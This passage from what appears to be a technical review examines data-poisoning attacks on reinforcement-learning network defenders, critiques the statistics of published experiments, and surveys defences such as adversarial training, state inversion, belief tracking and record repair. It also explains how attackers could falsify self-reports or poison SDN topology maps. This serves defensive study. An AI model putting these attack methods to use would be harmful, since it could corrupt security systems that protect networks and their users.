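| DDQN | N2D | 5,000 | 7 | 7 |
| DDQN | N2D | 50,000 | 3 | 1 |
| DDQN | N2D | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |
| N2D | DDQN | 5,000 | 7 | 8 |
| N2D | DDQN | 50,000 | 6 | 6 |
| N2D | DDQN | 500,000 | 3 | 3 |

Borchjes and colleagues conclude that DDQN is more vulnerable to poisoning and N2D more resilient. The results point that way, but ten games are too few to establish it. If poisoning had no effect, a gap at least as large as five wins against one would occur about 14 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). For three wins against one, the probability is 58 per cent. Pooling the two longer settings gives eight wins in 20 against two in 20. The probability is then 6.5 per cent, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

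These calculations assume that the games are independent, and they may not be. The researchers played each set of ten consecutively, so if the agents kept what they had learned, one game would affect the next. In the poisoned 50,000-turn games, for example, the N2D defender won the first six and lost the last four.

The defenders in this comparison also faced different attackers. The DDQN defender always played against an N2D attacker, and the N2D defender against a DDQN attacker. DDQN may therefore have lost more games because N2D attacks better, not because DDQN learns worse from false data. Testing both defenders against the same attacker would settle this.

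The longer games also may not have tested all of N2D. If the agent counts turns within each game, its DQN takes over completely only after 100,000 turns in the longest setting, but no game lasted more than 39,033 turns. Any resilience in those games may have come mainly from episodic control.

A more serious problem with the 5,000-turn results is that, in the poisoned games, the two arrangements have identical lists of game lengths: 40, 1,138, 99, 4,537 and 4,281 turns, followed by five games of 5,000. The winners differ, however. For example, the second game lasts 1,138 turns in both tables, but the attacker wins in one and the defender in the other. Two separate sets of games would almost never produce the same ten lengths in the same order, so one list is probably a copying error.

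The accompanying text has similar discrepancies. It says the N2D defender's winning games averaged 4,845 turns, but the table gives about 4,240. It also says the DDQN defender won three games by isolating the attacker before time ran out, but the table shows two. The N2D defender's table shows three, which suggests that the two sets of results were mixed up. The figures of seven and eight wins under poisoning are therefore unreliable.

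The published algorithm for the attack contains a mistake. It puts clean nodes on the list of false negatives and compromised nodes on the list of false positives. It then marks the false negatives as clean and the false positives as compromised, so no reading changes. The program that ran the experiment may well have been correct, but readers can't reproduce the attack from the published description.

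Borchjes and colleagues see a benefit in some poisoned games lasting longer, because a longer game produces more training data and so might produce a more robust defender. In the 500,000-turn games, the N2D defender's wins took an average of 15,593 turns with poisoning and 9,534 without it. But each average covers only three wins, and a single game of 39,033 turns accounts for the increase. The median fell from 7,783 turns to 4,917 with poisoning. More data also helps only if the defender can learn something correct from it, and the attacker was corrupting this data.

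The experiment compares poisoned learners with unpoisoned ones, so it measures the damage from poisoning. The researchers did not test whether poisoning also makes a defender more resistant to attack. That would require training one defender with poisoning and another without it, then testing both against the same new attack, as Behzadan and Munir did with their game-playing agents. The results therefore do not support the researchers' suggestion that a defender could keep training on attacked examples while in service.

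### Training against an opponent that learns

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the form of adversarial training that Han and colleagues hoped to try next. Pinto's team wanted simulated robots to cope with conditions that differed from those in training, such as a slippery floor or a heavier body. They couldn't list every possible difference, so they represented the differences as forces that push the robot off balance and trained a second agent to apply those forces.

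The two agents play a zero-sum game. If μ is the robot's policy, ν the adversary's policy and *R* the robot's expected total reward, the robot looks for the policy that does best against the worst adversary:

$$R^{*} = \max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ R(\mu, \nu)$$

Solving this exactly takes too much computation, so the algorithm alternates between training the robot for several rounds against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed robot. The adversary has to keep learning because a robot trained against a fixed one could just learn that adversary's behavior.

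Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary for each of five tasks and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without one. On four tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average, even when tested without disturbances. On the fifth, balancing a pendulum, the two methods did about equally well. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when mass and friction changed.

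The robot learns nothing from an adversary with no strength, but an adversary that is too strong can stop the robot from ever succeeding, which also leaves it with nothing to learn from. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable. The paper proposes dividing the robot's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, so that the adversary gains less from making them larger.

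Alternating training can also cycle without either side making progress. Suppose an attacker can reach the critical server by a northern or a southern route, and the defender can guard only one. If the defender learns to guard the north, the attacker learns to go south. The defender then switches to the south, and the attacker goes back to the north.

The double oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping old strategies. It starts with one strategy for each side, say an attacker who goes north and a defender who guards the north. The attacker's best response is to go south, which the algorithm adds to the attacker's list. The defender's best response is then to guard the south, which goes on the defender's list. At each stage, the algorithm finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to the listed strategies. Once both routes are on both lists, each side chooses between them with equal probability.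 The defender then stops half the attacks whatever the attacker does, and the algorithm ends because neither side can improve.

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applied this method to a defender that keeps changing its system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The algorithm will reach an equilibrium if there are finitely many strategies and it finds an exact best response each time. The second condition fails in a realistic network. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes that finding an exact best response is intractable, and uses deep reinforcement learning to approximate one. The defender might therefore face an attack that the algorithm did not find.

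In *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating such games, each side can act on any combination of devices in one step, so ten devices allow 1,024 combinations. The framework uses learned Q-values to guide its search instead of trying them all. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) also used the double oracle algorithm in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, both to train defenders that can handle varied attacks and to help assess whether a defender is reliable.

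### How well do these defenders handle new attackers?

A learning opponent is useful only if it learns to attack well. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025), Shahid, Ishum and colleagues trained two DQNs against each other on a simulated machine with 10 to 15 ports, the numbered entry points for network traffic. The attacker had to flood a vulnerable port with at least 300 requests, while the defender could set traps, limit traffic or close ports. The defender took the lead within the first 200 episodes and kept it.

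The reward scheme may have caused this outcome. The attacker earned 100 points for a successful attack and lost 0.25 for each attempt, so if each request counts as an attempt, it would lose 75 points attacking even the easiest port. Hitting a trap carried a further penalty of 80 points. The attacker therefore had little incentive to persist, and training against it may not prepare the defender for a more persistent attacker.

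Scripted attackers are the usual alternative. The second CAGE Challenge, a widely used test, simulates a company network with two of them. B_line uses prior knowledge of the network to go straight for an important operational server. Meander takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a third, RedSwitch, which begins as Meander and switches to B_line at a random moment. A defender that has learned to identify the attacker at the start of an episode and respond with a fixed plan would be unprepared for the switch.

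Training against more than one attacker can help a defender even against an attacker it has already seen. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained only against Meander did slightly worse against it than one trained against both scripts. The researchers suggest that training against both produced a stronger, more general policy.

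But a defender that can handle scripted attackers may still fail against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. In *The MAL Simulator*, every trained defender did significantly worse against an unfamiliar attacker of this kind. Averaged across the active defenders, this attacker reached more of its goals than any scripted one. It may have succeeded because it preferred a route that took less total time and had fewer steps the defender could observe.

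Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained attackers against two strong CAGE defenders. Neither scripted attacker ever disrupted the operational server against either defender. But a learned attacker with no new abilities disrupted it in 66 per cent of time steps against the defender that had won the contest.

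The result depended on how the attacker was trained. With the contest's reward function, a learned attacker managed only 3 per cent. Potteiger and colleagues instead rewarded the attacker for each stage of progress, such as gaining a foothold in the next part of the network. Researchers who tried only the contest's reward function might have concluded that the winning defender was secure.

The group then gave the attacker two new abilities: flooding machines with traffic to distract the defender, and a stealthy break-in that the defender detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. They retrained the other defender, KEEP, against the attackers that had learned to use these abilities and against the two scripts. The table shows the defender's average reward against the learned attacker; values closer to zero are better. The figures in brackets are the share of time steps in which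 the attacker disrupted the server.

| New abilities | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| Stealth | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

Retraining therefore worked very well against these attackers and made the defender only slightly worse against the old ones. The defender's reward against B_line fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9, depending on the new abilities. However, Potteiger and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the improved defender. In the example of the two routes, this is like stopping once the defender has learned to guard the south. A new attacker might find another weakness, as the first attacker found one in the contest winner.

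### What a learning opponent leaves intact

None of these opponents corrupts the defender's training data. When the adversary of Pinto and colleagues pushes a robot, the task becomes harder, but the robot still observes where it ends up and receives the correct reward for being there. Similarly, if an attacker finds a new route through a network and the defender loses the critical server because it guarded the wrong machine, the defender learns that its choice was bad.

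If a poisoner's false readings hide the loss of a critical file server, even a defender that has trained against hundreds of attackers will isolate a laptop instead and learn the wrong lesson from the loss. It can't tell from its experience with other attackers that the readings are false.

The stealthy break-in in the CAGE experiment comes closer to poisoning, because it produces many false negatives. But it produces no false alarms to draw the defender towards healthy machines. More importantly, the simulator calculates the defender's reward from the true state of the network, including intrusions the defender can't see. The defender receives a penalty when it misses one, so it can learn to act before the evidence is complete. The SDN defender in the 2018 experiments calculates its reward from its own readings, so it may receive no penalty for an intrusion it can't see.

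Researchers could combine the two ideas by letting the learning opponent choose false readings. Wu and colleagues describe a related method that trains the agent in a "state-adversarial" version of its task, in which an attacker alters what the agent observes. In a simulator, the reward can still come from the true state, so the agent can learn which readings are unreliable. This could help a defender withstand false readings when it makes a decision.

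Adversarial training in a simulator would protect the defender less once it was in service and learning from rewards based on false readings, because further training could overwrite what it had learned. In Behzadan and Munir's experiments, game-playing agents that saw mostly altered screens lost their skill, even though they were playing at or near their best when the attack began and received accurate scores throughout.

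## Can the defender find and reverse the false readings?

Raising rewards by 5 per cent did not work well on the 100-node network, so Han and colleagues tried to reverse the false readings. Their inversion defence searches each record for readings that the attacker may have falsified and flips them back. Under the strongest attack in the follow-up study, the critical server was compromised in almost 100 per cent of runs without this defence and in less than 30 per cent on average with it. But the search relies on the defender's own Q-values, which the attacker is corrupting, and it can flip readings that were true.

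### How the inversion defence works

The attacker adds false readings δ to the true state *s'* to reduce the Q-value of the best next action. The defence runs a similar search in the opposite direction. It starts from the state the defender receives, *s'* + δ, and looks for changes δ' that raise the Q-value of the defender's preferred action:

$$a' = \arg\max_{a} Q(s' + \delta, a), \qquad \delta' = \arg\max_{\Delta} Q(s' + \delta + \Delta,\, a')$$

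If the two searches mirror each other exactly, δ' equals −δ and the corrected state is the true one.

The defence flips the status of one node at a time, recalculates the Q-value of the preferred action, and restores the status. Among the nodes reported as compromised, it treats those whose flips give the highest Q-values as false positives. It picks the most likely false negatives in the same way from the nodes reported as clean. It then flips all the chosen nodes and returns the corrected experience (*s*, *a*, *s'* + δ + δ', *r'*). The defender can train on this experience alone or together with the original. For A3C, the defence uses the probability of the preferred action instead of its Q-value.

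The defence tries flipping the reading of every node in the network because it has no information about which ones the attacker can falsify. It also needs a guess at the number of false readings per step, and the published algorithm always flips that many. The algorithm compares the possible flips only with one another, never with the state as received, so it makes the best-scoring flips even if every flip lowers the Q-value. It therefore adds false readings to a record that nobody has tampered with.

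The algorithm also leaves the reward *r'* unchanged, although the defender calculated it from the false readings. This may matter little when the attacker adds one false alarm for each compromised node it hides, because the number of nodes reported as compromised stays the same.

### One right correction and one wrong one

In the toy network with the printer, the true readings for laptop 1, laptop 2, the printer and the file server are 1 0 0 1. The right move is isolating the file server, and that move has a Q-value of 1.6. The table shows invented Q-values for two attacks on this state. For both, the defence assumes one false positive and one false negative.

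| Reading the defence flips | Defender sees 0 0 1 1: Q-value of isolating the file server | Defender sees 1 1 0 0: Q-value of isolating laptop 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Laptop 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Laptop 2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Printer | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| File server | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first attack, the attacker can only hide laptop 1 and raise a false alarm about the printer. Isolating the file server then has a lower value but is still the defender's preferred action. Among the two nodes reported as compromised, flipping the printer's reading gives the higher Q-value, and among the two reported as clean, flipping laptop 1's does. Flipping both restores the true state, 1 0 0 1, and raises the learning target for the defender's previous move from 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.67 back to 1.94.

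In the second attack, the attacker hides the file server's compromise and raises a false alarm about laptop 2, and the defender now prefers to isolate laptop 1. The defence correctly clears laptop 2 but then marks the printer as compromised instead of the file server, because isolating laptop 1 would look like a very bad action if the file server were compromised. The result is 1 0 1 0, with the file server's compromise still hidden. If isolating laptop 1 is worth 2.1 in this state, the target becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 2.39. The true target was 1.94 and the false readings had raised it to 2.21, so the correction increases the error from 0.27 to 0.45.

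The defence can therefore reverse an attack that weakens the defender's preference for the right action but leaves it as the first choice. If the attack has changed the first choice, the defence searches for the state that best supports the wrong action.

### The test against the strongest attack

The attacker in these tests added two false readings of each kind per step, while the defender assumed one, two or three of each. The drop to less than 30 per cent is an average over these tests, so the defence can help even when the defender assumes the wrong number. But losing the critical server in close to 30 per cent of runs would still be a high failure rate, and this attacker did not try to work around the defence.

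The group also tested the defence with no attack, while the defender still assumed two false readings of each kind. In most cases the defender learned the best actions, and in the remaining DDQN cases it preserved only one node fewer. This is surprising if the program followed the published algorithm, which would have put up to four errors into every accurate record. Perhaps the errors did little harm because they favoured the action the defender already preferred, which was often the right one without tampering. Keeping the original records would also have helped, but Han and colleagues don't report separate results for training with and without them.

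They don't report how many of the corrections were right, either. Without that figure, it's unclear whether the defence worked by finding the false readings or by varying the training data, which would make the defender rely less on any single node. Flipping the same number of nodes at random would test this. If random flips protected the defender equally well, the search would be unnecessary.

### What the search depends on, and what it costs

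A defender that trained on accurate readings before the attack has good Q-values for judging later readings. If the attacker is present from the first episode, the Q-values are meaningless at first, so the defender's first corrections are arbitrary. The defender then learns from those corrections and uses the resulting Q-values to make the next ones.

Choosing the most favourable reading also biases the defender towards optimism, much as choosing the highest Q-value does in DQN. In van Hasselt and colleagues' idealised case, the flip that looks best out of 95 equally good ones would be overrated by 0.98 on average. DDQN should remove part of this bias, because the defence chooses the flips with the main network and DDQN values the corrected state with its target network.

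The search also takes a lot of computation. In the strongest attack, the attacker has ten candidate nodes, so it evaluates at most ten altered states per record, while the defence evaluates 100. Han and colleagues say this slows training significantly, and they suggest searching only the nodes whose false readings do the most damage. Testing combinations of nodes would avoid some mistakes but require far more evaluations. If five nodes appear compromised and 95 appear clean, there are 10 × 4,465 = 44,650 ways to choose two of each. Modern hardware can evaluate 100 states in one batch, so the simple search would be less of a burden now, but testing combinations for every record would still be slow.

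### Compressing the state

In an appendix, Han and colleagues describe another defence, which compresses the state before the defender learns from it. During pre-training, the DDQN defender takes random actions and gathers experiences without updating its neural network. The defence uses this data to build a mapping from the full row of bits to a smaller set of numbers. From then on, the neural network receives only the compressed state. The attacker doesn't know the mapping, so false readings chosen for the original state may not work on the compressed one.

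The group compared two standard ways to build the mapping. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of readings that vary most in the data, while factor analysis looks for a few hidden factors that explain why readings vary together. Factor analysis worked better. Most of the attacker's later, calculated attacks failed if it had falsified only random nodes during pre-training. But if it used calculated attacks from the start, it poisoned the mapping too, and the defence was not effective.

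The defence therefore needs a period when the attacker is absent or careless, and the defender cannot know when that is. A detector by Xiang and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues describe in their survey, has a similar requirement. It applies principal component analysis to a robot's normal path-planning data, then flags inputs that fit the usual patterns poorly. It needs no knowledge of the attack, but it does need examples of normal data.

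### Checking readings against earlier ones

The inversion defence examines each state on its own, although earlier readings can expose a false one. In the toy network, the readings were 1 0 0 0 before the attacker took the file server. Laptop 2 connects only to the file server, so the attacker can't infect it without taking the file server first. The false state 1 1 0 0 therefore can't occur one step later.

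Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, turn this kind of reasoning into a defence. Their agent keeps a set *M<sub>t</sub>* of possible true states and updates it at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t \,\} \cap B(\tilde{s}_{t+1})$$

The first part contains every state the agent could have reached from the previous set. The second, *B*, contains every state the attacker could have disguised as the observed one. The agent then chooses the action with the highest worst-case Q-value across the set.

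If the defender waits in state 1 0 0 0 of the toy network, the next state is either 1 0 0 1, where the attacker has taken the file server, or 1 0 0 0, where it hasn't. Either could produce the observed 1 1 0 0 if the attacker can add up to one false reading of each kind. Isolating the file server is worth 1.6 in the first state and 0.7 in the second. If isolating laptop 1 is worth 0.4 and 2.4, its worst case (0.4) is lower than the file server's (0.7), so the defender isolates the file server. The inversion defence instead settled on a state that suited isolating laptop 1.

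Sun and Zheng tested the method in a small grid world, where an agent has to find gold and avoid a bomb. Under one strong attack, an ordinary DQN averaged a reward of −53, pessimism alone averaged −71, tracking possible states alone averaged 46, and the two combined averaged 176. Each average covers only ten episodes and the results varied widely, but the combination's lead is large.

For Pong, a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data, replaced the tracking. Under the largest alterations, the ordinary DQN lost by the maximum of 21 points, while the defended player won by 18 to 21 points, depending on the attack and the version of the defence. This method relies on the fact that altered screens rarely look like real ones. A false row of network bits is often a possible state of the network, so tracking the attacker's possible moves seems better suited to SDN.

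The method can't yet protect a defender that learns while in use, because the agent has to see the true states and rewards during training. It also depends on knowing how the attacker can move. For example, if an employee opened an infected attachment on laptop 2, the state 1 1 0 0 would be genuine, but the defender would wrongly rule it out. The SDN defender's detection system also misses some compromised nodes even without tampering, so the defender would have to allow for ordinary errors as well as deliberate ones.

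A defender can also learn which changes are normal instead of deriving them from a map. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a detector that does this for the second CAGE Challenge. They recorded the state, the defender's action and the next state for a million transitions against each of the two scripted attackers. The detector raises an alarm if a new transition is too rare in these records, and the defender then restores the affected machine to a safe state.

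When the detector flagged only transitions absent from its data, it raised an alarm in 1.5 per cent of ordinary episodes against Meander and 0.1 per cent against B_line. Raising the threshold to a probability of 10⁻⁵ increased these shares to 100 and 78.2 per cent. If the probability is a share of the million records, this threshold flags any transition that occurred about ten times or fewer, and an episode of 100 steps usually contains one. The detector is therefore practical only at its least sensitive setting.

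At that setting, it detected the attacker's switch from Meander to B_line at the next step. With restoration, each episode had at most two unfamiliar transitions. Samaddar and colleagues did not test false readings. Many false states would probably look unfamiliar, but an attacker who was present while the defender gathered its records could make them look normal. The attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to keep the defender restoring healthy machines.

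*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* presents a way to predict the attacker's actions while the defender is in use, which could serve as a cross-check. An alarm far from the predicted move would be suspicious. But the prediction is based on the defender's observations, so false readings could corrupt it too.

The defender's behaviour can also reveal an attack. Wu and colleagues describe a detector, designed by Tekgul and colleagues, that compares an agent's sequence of actions with its usual pattern. It is less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks and can raise many false alarms in short tasks, where it has few actions to compare. A network defender that needs only four or five moves would therefore be difficult to monitor this way.

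### Repairing records or limiting their influence

A defender that trains on stored records can examine a whole sequence before deciding which parts are false. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two diffusion models for this. The first learns from the partly corrupted data, with so much added noise that it is less likely to learn the corruption as a normal pattern. It gives each record a score, and records above a threshold count as corrupted. The second model learns from the remaining records and repairs the corrupted ones. Both models use neighbouring time steps as well as the record itself, and the repaired data was more useful than when they used the record alone.

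Liu and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the data for simulated robots, in some tests with changes calculated to do as much damage as possible. In those tests, repairing the data raised the average score across five learning algorithms from 32.4 to 40.4. Deleting the corrupted records did not fully restore performance, especially when data was scarce, because it broke up the sequences. This is evidence against defences that discard suspicious experiences, such as the reward filter for wireless networks.

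In the SDN attacks, however, the attacker may falsify every record, which leaves no clean majority to learn from. The robots' data is also made up of continuous measurements, so a corrupted value can look out of place. A network reading is either 0 or 1, so a false value can be detected only from the surrounding readings.

Repairing camera images has the same advantage over repairing network readings. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) describes a system that learns to repair corrupted images without labels for the type of corruption. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares repairing every image a robot receives with repairing only those that fail a quality check. In 300 test cases with noise and partly covered images, repair helped the robot succeed more often and made little difference when the images were clean. A similar check could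 stop the inversion defence from altering accurate records, but it would have to detect tampering from something other than the quality of a single reading.

Another approach assumes that some records are false and limits how much each can affect the Q-values. The algorithm in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) collects many visits to the same state-action pair before updating its Q-value. It pulls extreme rewards and next-state values back to set limits, then averages the two separately, so a single false record has little influence however extreme it is.

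They prove the first guarantee for this kind of Q-learning when an attacker corrupts both rewards and next states. With enough data, the remaining error in any Q-value is at most a constant times

$$\max\left(\frac{\tilde{\sigma}\,\varepsilon_s}{(1-\gamma)^2},\ \frac{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where ε<sub>s</sub> and ε<sub>r</sub> are the probabilities that a next state or a reward is false, and the two σ terms reflect the size and variability of the true rewards. If both σ terms are 1, γ is 0.9 and 1 per cent of each kind of record is false, both expressions equal 1. The limit does not grow with the size of the false values. In simulations where the attacker replaced up to 1 per cent of rewards with −1,000,000, ordinary Q-learning went badly wrong, while the new algorithm stayed close to the correct Q-values.

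Maity and Mitra's guarantee does not cover Han and colleagues' attack. Maity and Mitra let the attacker choose what to falsify, but it can do so only at random steps, and the learner always knows the true state in which it acted. Han and colleagues' attacker can falsify every step, and the defender treats each false next state as the state in which it takes its next action. Maity and Mitra's algorithm also stores Q-values in a table and has to visit each state-action pair repeatedly. Even the 32-node network has far too many states for that, so a defender would first have to group similar states. The attacker could then try to falsify readings so that the defender assigns them to the wrong group.

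## Could a real attacker corrupt the training data?

A real attacker would struggle to rewrite a defender's records as freely as the attacker in the SDN experiments does, but it may not need to. It can make a machine it controls send false reports about itself, and researchers have given SDN controllers a false map of the network without forging any records. An attacker can also mislead a learning defender by imitating ordinary users, or by supplying the software or practice opponents that the defender trains with. Most tests of these methods used video games, or controllers without a learning defender, so there is little evidence of how much they would harm a network defender.

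### The objection

The most direct criticism of the SDN experiments comes from researchers at the US National Security Agency and MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) cite both of Han and colleagues' studies as work in which the attacker changes rewards or observations directly. They argue that in a real network this data comes from logs, databases and traffic records, whose integrity the owner can protect with cryptography.

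They also doubt that an attacker who could rewrite logs and traffic on this scale would start with the learning agent, because the attacker would have easier ways to harm the network. But they expect attackers to target the agent later, as owners secure the rest of the system.

*Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) repeats the argument and gives encryption as an example of such protection. Encryption alone only hides a record's contents. To detect changes, the owner needs authentication, in which the sender attaches a code calculated from the record and a secret key. If someone intercepted a reward and changed it from +0.6 to −0.6, the code would no longer match.

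Han and colleagues say little about how their attacker gets access. They describe reward flipping as an extreme case of a corrupted reward channel, which could result from faulty sensors or a hijack. Three of Han's co-authors on the SDN studies, Montague, Erfani and Rubinstein, have since taken a position closer to the critics'. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, argues that an attacker with this much control over training would have no need to attack the learner.

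### An authentic record can still be false

Authentication shows who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the record was true when it was written. If a machine's status comes from software on that machine, an attacker who takes over the machine can use its key to sign a false report.

In the toy network with the printer, the attacker has just taken over the file server, and the true readings are 1 0 0 1. The attacker can now make the file server report itself as clean, in which case the defender sees 1 0 0 0. This one false report lowers the Q-value of isolating the file server from 1.6 to 0.7. Isolating laptop 1 is worth 2.4 in this state, so the defender isolates the laptop. Under the illustrative reward rule, the false report also raises the reward for having waited from 0.5 to 0.75, because the defender counts one compromised machine instead of two.

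Molina-Markham and colleagues built FARLAND, a framework for training network defenders. In its emulated networks, malicious software on a compromised machine can replace any program there with a fake one and so corrupt the defender's observations. The machines themselves report some of those observations, such as the number of failed connections.

An owner can reduce the problem by watching machines from outside. FARLAND's monitor runs at a lower level than the virtual machines it observes, and a switch can count a machine's traffic without relying on the machine's own report. But an outside monitor has to infer from behaviour whether a machine is compromised, so it may miss a stealthy intruder.

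False self-reports explain false negatives better than false positives, because an attacker can make a machine it controls report itself as clean. To raise a false alarm about a clean machine, the attacker would have to tamper with another machine's report or provoke a real alarm, for example by sending traffic that makes the clean machine respond suspiciously. In the version of the 2018 attack that could falsify the status of only four nodes, the two nodes the attacker could hide were among those it held from the start. If nodes report their own status, the attacker needs no extra access to hide those two. However, Han and colleagues combined false negatives with false positives, so their results don't show how much damage an attacker could do just by hiding its own machines.

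### False links in the controller's map

The SDN defender sees the status of each machine, but more than half of the bits in its state describe links. Han and colleagues did not tamper with these bits, but network security researchers have found many ways to falsify a controller's information about links.

To find links between switches, the controller tells a switch, A, to send a discovery packet out of one of its ports. The neighbouring switch, B, returns the packet to the controller, which concludes that A is connected to B. If B instead forwards the packet to a third switch, C, and C returns it, the controller wrongly concludes that A is connected directly to C, because the packet contains no record of the switches it passed through. An authentication code on the packet wouldn't detect the false link, since the packet hasn't been altered.

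*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) described early attacks of this kind and proposed a detector called TopoGuard. *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* (Skowyra, Xu and colleagues, 2018) described two attacks that got past both TopoGuard and a second detector. These attacks can require little access. A 2019 review, *Experimental Security Analysis of Controller Software in SDNs*, cites experiments in which one infected machine was enough to create a false one-way link, and two were enough for a two-way link.

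*Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source controllers and ten discovery protocols. All of them were vulnerable to at least one kind of false link. The table gives the paper's findings for authentication in general and for OpenDaylight, the controller used in the SDN experiments.

| How the attacker creates a false link | What it must control | Does authentication stop it? | Does OpenDaylight stop it? |
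|---|---|---|---|
| Forging discovery information | An ordinary machine | Yes | Yes |
| Forging discovery information | A switch | No | No |
| Replaying an old packet | An ordinary machine | Only if the secret keeps changing | Yes |
| Relaying a genuine packet | A switch | No | No |
| Adding forwarding rules that divert packets | A controller application or a fellow controller | No | No |

Cryptography therefore makes the attack harder but does not guarantee an accurate map. Against OpenDaylight, an intruder who has infected only a few laptops can't use the attacks in the table that start from an ordinary machine. The intruder must control a switch, an application running on the controller, or another controller in the same group.

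In *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (2024), Chen, La Porta and colleagues demonstrated the attack in the last row on five controllers, including OpenDaylight, whose developers acknowledged the flaw. In a test on a 36-node network, the false map was 92 per cent similar to the real one, but it caused over 60 per cent more traffic flows to pass the attacker's eavesdropping point.

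The objection about easier targets also applies here, because an attacker who can add forwarding rules could redirect the traffic directly. Chen and colleagues answer that direct redirection is easy to detect. A controller with a false map chooses the bad routes itself and can keep doing so indefinitely. Poisoning a learning defender could have a similar appeal, because the defender would keep making bad decisions through its normal channels even after the attacker stopped interfering.

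A false map could also distort the defender's rewards. In the toy network of five machines, a false link that made one isolated machine appear connected would raise the reward by 0.25. If the defender recalculated the reward from its own readings, it would get the same wrong value. But the researchers who developed these attacks tested them on controllers, not on learning defenders. False links also may not cause the same mistakes as the false machine readings that Han and colleagues used.

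An owner may also be able to block much of this route. Chen and colleagues designed a protocol that randomises discovery packets and mixes in others that look like normal traffic, so that an attacker can't easily pick them out. It stopped every attack in the table. On a network with 252 links, it typically detected a malicious relay in about four seconds, and it raised processor use by 13 percentage points. It still depends on the main controller being trustworthy.

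### Misleading the defender with truthful records

Molina-Markham and colleagues consider indirect manipulation a more realistic threat than rewriting records. The attacker uses the machines it controls to do what an ordinary user might do, such as copying files or sending messages. The records of these actions are accurate, but the defender can learn the wrong lesson from them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one machine in ten is compromised. The defender sees bursts of file copying in 50 per cent of readings from compromised machines and 5 per cent of readings from clean ones. A machine showing a burst therefore has about a 53 per cent chance of being compromised. If the attacker copies files less often during training, so that its machines show bursts in only 10 per cent of readings, that chance falls to 18 per cent. The defender learns, correctly for that period, that isolating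 a machine after a burst is usually a mistake. When the attacker later copies files more often, the defender may fail to isolate its machines.

Molina-Markham and colleagues divide the attacker's task into two steps. It first chooses an observation *ô* that would push the defender's policy π towards actions that benefit the attacker, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid \hat{o})}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{r}_t\right]$$

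where *r̂* is a reward that reflects the attacker's goals. It then has to work out which actions on the network would be most likely to produce that observation. This second step limits the attacker in a way that direct tampering does not. It can't report a clean machine as compromised by changing a bit, and no sequence of ordinary actions may produce the observation it wants.

They also warn that an attacker could make the defender's actions fail. If the defender tries to isolate a machine and fails, it may learn that isolation doesn't work. They did not test this attack.

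### The FARLAND experiment

Molina-Markham and colleagues tested deception on a network of ten machines, where an attacker tried to steal a sensitive file. The defender could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network containing a fake version of the file. It received a larger reward for trapping the attacker in a decoy than for isolating it, and a penalty for unnecessary action against well-behaved machines. Each episode ended when the attacker stole either file, or after 100 steps.

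The researchers first trained defenders against an attacker that used no deception. They tried various learning rates with A3C, APEX-DQN (a version of DQN that gathers experience in many parallel processes), and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts its action probabilities in small steps. With all three algorithms, the attacker usually got a file, but some defenders learned to let it steal the fake one. The best APEX-DQN defender's average reward approached 1. A PPO defender with a high learning rate instead settled on a policy that let the attacker steal the real file most of the time.

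The researchers then trained an APEX-DQN defender against an attacker that added ordinary-looking actions to the theft. The attacker now stole the real file most of the time, and the defender did not learn a suitable policy.

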